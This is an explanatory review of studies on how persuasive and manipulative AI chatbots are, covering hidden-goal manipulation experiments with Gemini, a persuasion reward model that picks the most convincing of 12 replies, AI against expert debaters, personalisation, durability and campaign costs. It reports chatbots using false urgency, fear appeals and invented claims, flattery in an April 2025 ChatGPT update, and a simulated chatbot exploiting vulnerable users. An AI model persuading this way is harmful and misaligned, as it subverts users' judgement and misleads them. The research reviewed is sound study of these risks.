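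Suppose a lender's chatbot falsely tells a customer that an offer ends tonight. Even if she ignores it, the chatbot has tried to subvert her judgement, which the researchers call process harm. If she takes out a loan she can't afford, there is also outcome harm. If an accurate table of interest rates convinces her instead, that is rational persuasion, even if she later regrets the loan. The EU's AI Act is narrower, banning manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update was different, since nobody had told ChatGPT to persuade users of a particular view.

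### Google DeepMind's test in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health, and the researchers then assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

- a chat with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics;
- a chat with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive people or invent information;
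- a set of cards that argued mostly for one side.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it. In the policy test, they could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance test, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their choice. In the health test, they could give up some of their bonus to try one of two food supplements. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

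| Subject | Beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots changed more beliefs than the cards did | Both got more people to sign a petition, but not to donate |
| Finance | Both changed more beliefs, and the manipulative one strengthened the most | Both got more people to stake their bonus, but not to ask for a financial adviser |
| Health | The manipulative one reversed more preferences; the other strengthened fewer than the cards did | No clear difference |

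The results for health may have been weak because participants found the chatbot repetitive on this subject and because the cards, which imitated focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive. People in India were more likely to act on policy and health questions than people in the UK and US, although the conversations strengthened their beliefs less often.

The researchers then had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, false urgency and turning people against other groups. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot that was meant to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. Yet the two chatbots were about equally effective on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while maligning others was associated with more. These are correlations,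 and a chatbot might appeal to fear because a user is already resisting. Still, a developer who only counts manipulative tactics before releasing a model can't tell how much it will influence people.

Some of the chatbots' advantage over the cards may come from ordinary conversation rather than manipulation because, unlike cards, chatbots can answer questions. Both chatbots also hid their goal. To isolate the effect of manipulation, researchers would need another group that talked to a chatbot that stated its goal and argued honestly.

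### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. If people who talked to a persuasive chatbot averaged 58 and a control group averaged 50, the effect would be 8 points.

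| Change to the chatbot | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Post-training | Up to 51% more persuasive |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 27% more persuasive (10.6 points against 8.3) |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 points more |
| Giving it personal data about the user | 0.43 points more |

The most successful post-training method for persuasion used a reward model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. OpenAI's approval signal, by contrast, rewarded answers that users liked.

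The method raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could therefore build persuasive chatbots outside the big companies' safeguards. These people would still need a good reward model, and the one in this study required tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

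Ordinary post-training can matter as much. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version. The researchers predict a smaller gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

### More claims, and more false ones

The instruction to use facts worked better than instructions based on psychological theories, such as appealing to the user's moral values. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Overall, an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with professionals' rated 81% of the claims accurate.

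But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive conditions. It came to 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were inaccurate shows what this would mean for a user:

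Average: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 false claims per conversation
Most persuasive: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 false claims per conversation

The user would hear about seven times as many falsehoods, although the share of claims that are false would less than double.

The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. One training method also made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to reduce a chatbot's errors without making it less persuasive, which would bring it closer to rational persuasion. But someone who only wants to change minds has no reason to do this.

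### Debaters and canvassers

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared chatbots with expert debaters. It recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and could win up to £1,000.

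| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then used more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

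Speed and length explain much of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Because the researchers limited speed and length together, the experiment can't show which matters more. It also doesn't show why making more claims is more persuasive. People may respond to the number of claims, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to them.

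Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had previously raised more than £800,000. The AI explained what a donation would achieve. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference is more certain.

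The canvassers had to type and couldn't paste in prepared text, so the result may not hold for face-to-face fundraising. A £1 bonus is also a small stake, and success at changing people's attitudes may not predict success at changing what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which fact-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act.

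In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants shopping for a book chose one of five. Between 22.4% and 61.1% chose a sponsored book, depending on the condition, compared with the 20% expected if they had chosen at random.

### Does it help to know the individual?

Models can infer a user's age, income or culture from a conversation, so a chatbot could in principle tailor its arguments to each person. The *Science* study found little benefit from this kind of tailoring. The researchers gave models people's initial views and their reasons for holding them, and in some versions nine further facts, such as age and party. None of the methods added more than 1 point.

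The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In the experiment, 900 people took part in short debates against a human or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds than a human of increasing the participant's agreement. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the result corresponds to

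1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%

of the cases in which one of the two was more persuasive than the other.

That figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it combines the effect of the data with any general advantage of GPT-4. The researchers' 2024 working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 without personal data had 21.3% higher odds of persuading people than humans did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

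Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data is a better test of personalisation. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference, but according to their *Author Correction* (September 2026), the data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The data might therefore have made no difference or more than doubled the odds. With about 150 debates in most conditions, the study was too small to tell, so it doesn't contradict the *Science* result.

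Other experiments also disagree:

- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's tailored political messages worked no better than generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they add that this doesn't show personalisation can't work, and that they expect other studies to find a benefit.
- Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages.
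- Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched political adverts to people's personalities. Salvi and colleagues describe the tailored adverts as slightly more persuasive.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes messages that signal they are meant for the reader from messages whose content addresses the reader's actual reasons. Knowing someone's age and education helps more with the first kind. People also explain their objections during a conversation, so a file of personal data may add little. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and Margetts tested tailored messages without any conversation and still found no advantage.

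Wrong guesses about a person can also cancel out the benefit of personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested written appeals for donations. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one of its two studies, but appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Suppose a correct guess adds 2 points and a wrong one subtracts 3. A chatbot that guesses right 70% of the time gains only 0.5 points on average (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3), and one that is right 60% of the time gains nothing. Models that infer a user's culture from weak evidence, such as a mention of miso soup, will often guess wrong.

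A small average could hide a large effect on a few people. If personal data moved 2% of users by 21.5 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would be 0.43 points, the same as in the *Science* study. No experiment has shown this, but in simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to exploit only the susceptible 2% of users. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people to future research. Such attempts might be hard to spot. In the PsyPost article *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, Salvi said that personal data left no detectable trace in the style of GPT-4's arguments.

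### How long the effects last

Estimates of how much persuasion lasts depend on how long researchers wait to measure it. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a Claude model argued for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

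The comparison with debaters and canvassers had the longest follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

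An effect of 1.9 points is small, but it came from one conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. Its persistence also counts against the suspicion that participants merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for months. Many people talk to the same chatbot every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

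### Getting people to talk to a persuasive bot

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most were paid. A political campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, then keep them interested. Chen and colleagues tested the first step with adverts on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. Even when they offered people $1 to chat, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert (less than 1%) wrote two or more messages.

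They estimated the cost of changing one person's mind as

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / share of those people persuaded

With the unpaid adverts, each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. If the conversations persuaded 5% of people, as in the survey after five weeks, each persuaded voter would cost $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. This fell to $53 with the paid adverts and $48 with a survey platform. An ordinary video advert would cost an estimated $100 per persuaded voter.

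The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends heavily on the assumption that it keeps its full effect in real life, while a video keeps only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. The researchers had asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive when people aren't told to pay attention, and 1% was the lowest answer. With the median answer, 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Videos also reach many more people. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots didn't yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing campaigns. They tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may persuade more people per conversation, but a campaign still has to get people to start those conversations.

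Campaigns may find other ways to do this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Their sources include a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports show that campaigns are interested in the method, but none of the experiments described here measured its effect on votes in a real election. A general-purpose chatbot wouldn't face the same problem, because its users start the conversations themselves, so its developer could influence them without paying for an advert.

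### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to protect them from being persuaded. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself either as a human or as an AI, and the immediate persuasive effect was identical. A law requiring chatbots to identify themselves would prevent one kind of deception, but on this evidence it wouldn't make the chatbots less persuasive.

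In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. Warning people about bias might therefore help them resist a slanted chatbot. But it can also make them reject accurate corrections, since ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists in this experiment.

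Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies removed its advantage over the coached debaters, but the AI still persuaded people about as well as they did. The limit would also make a chatbot less useful for ordinary questions, and anyone who runs an open model could ignore it.
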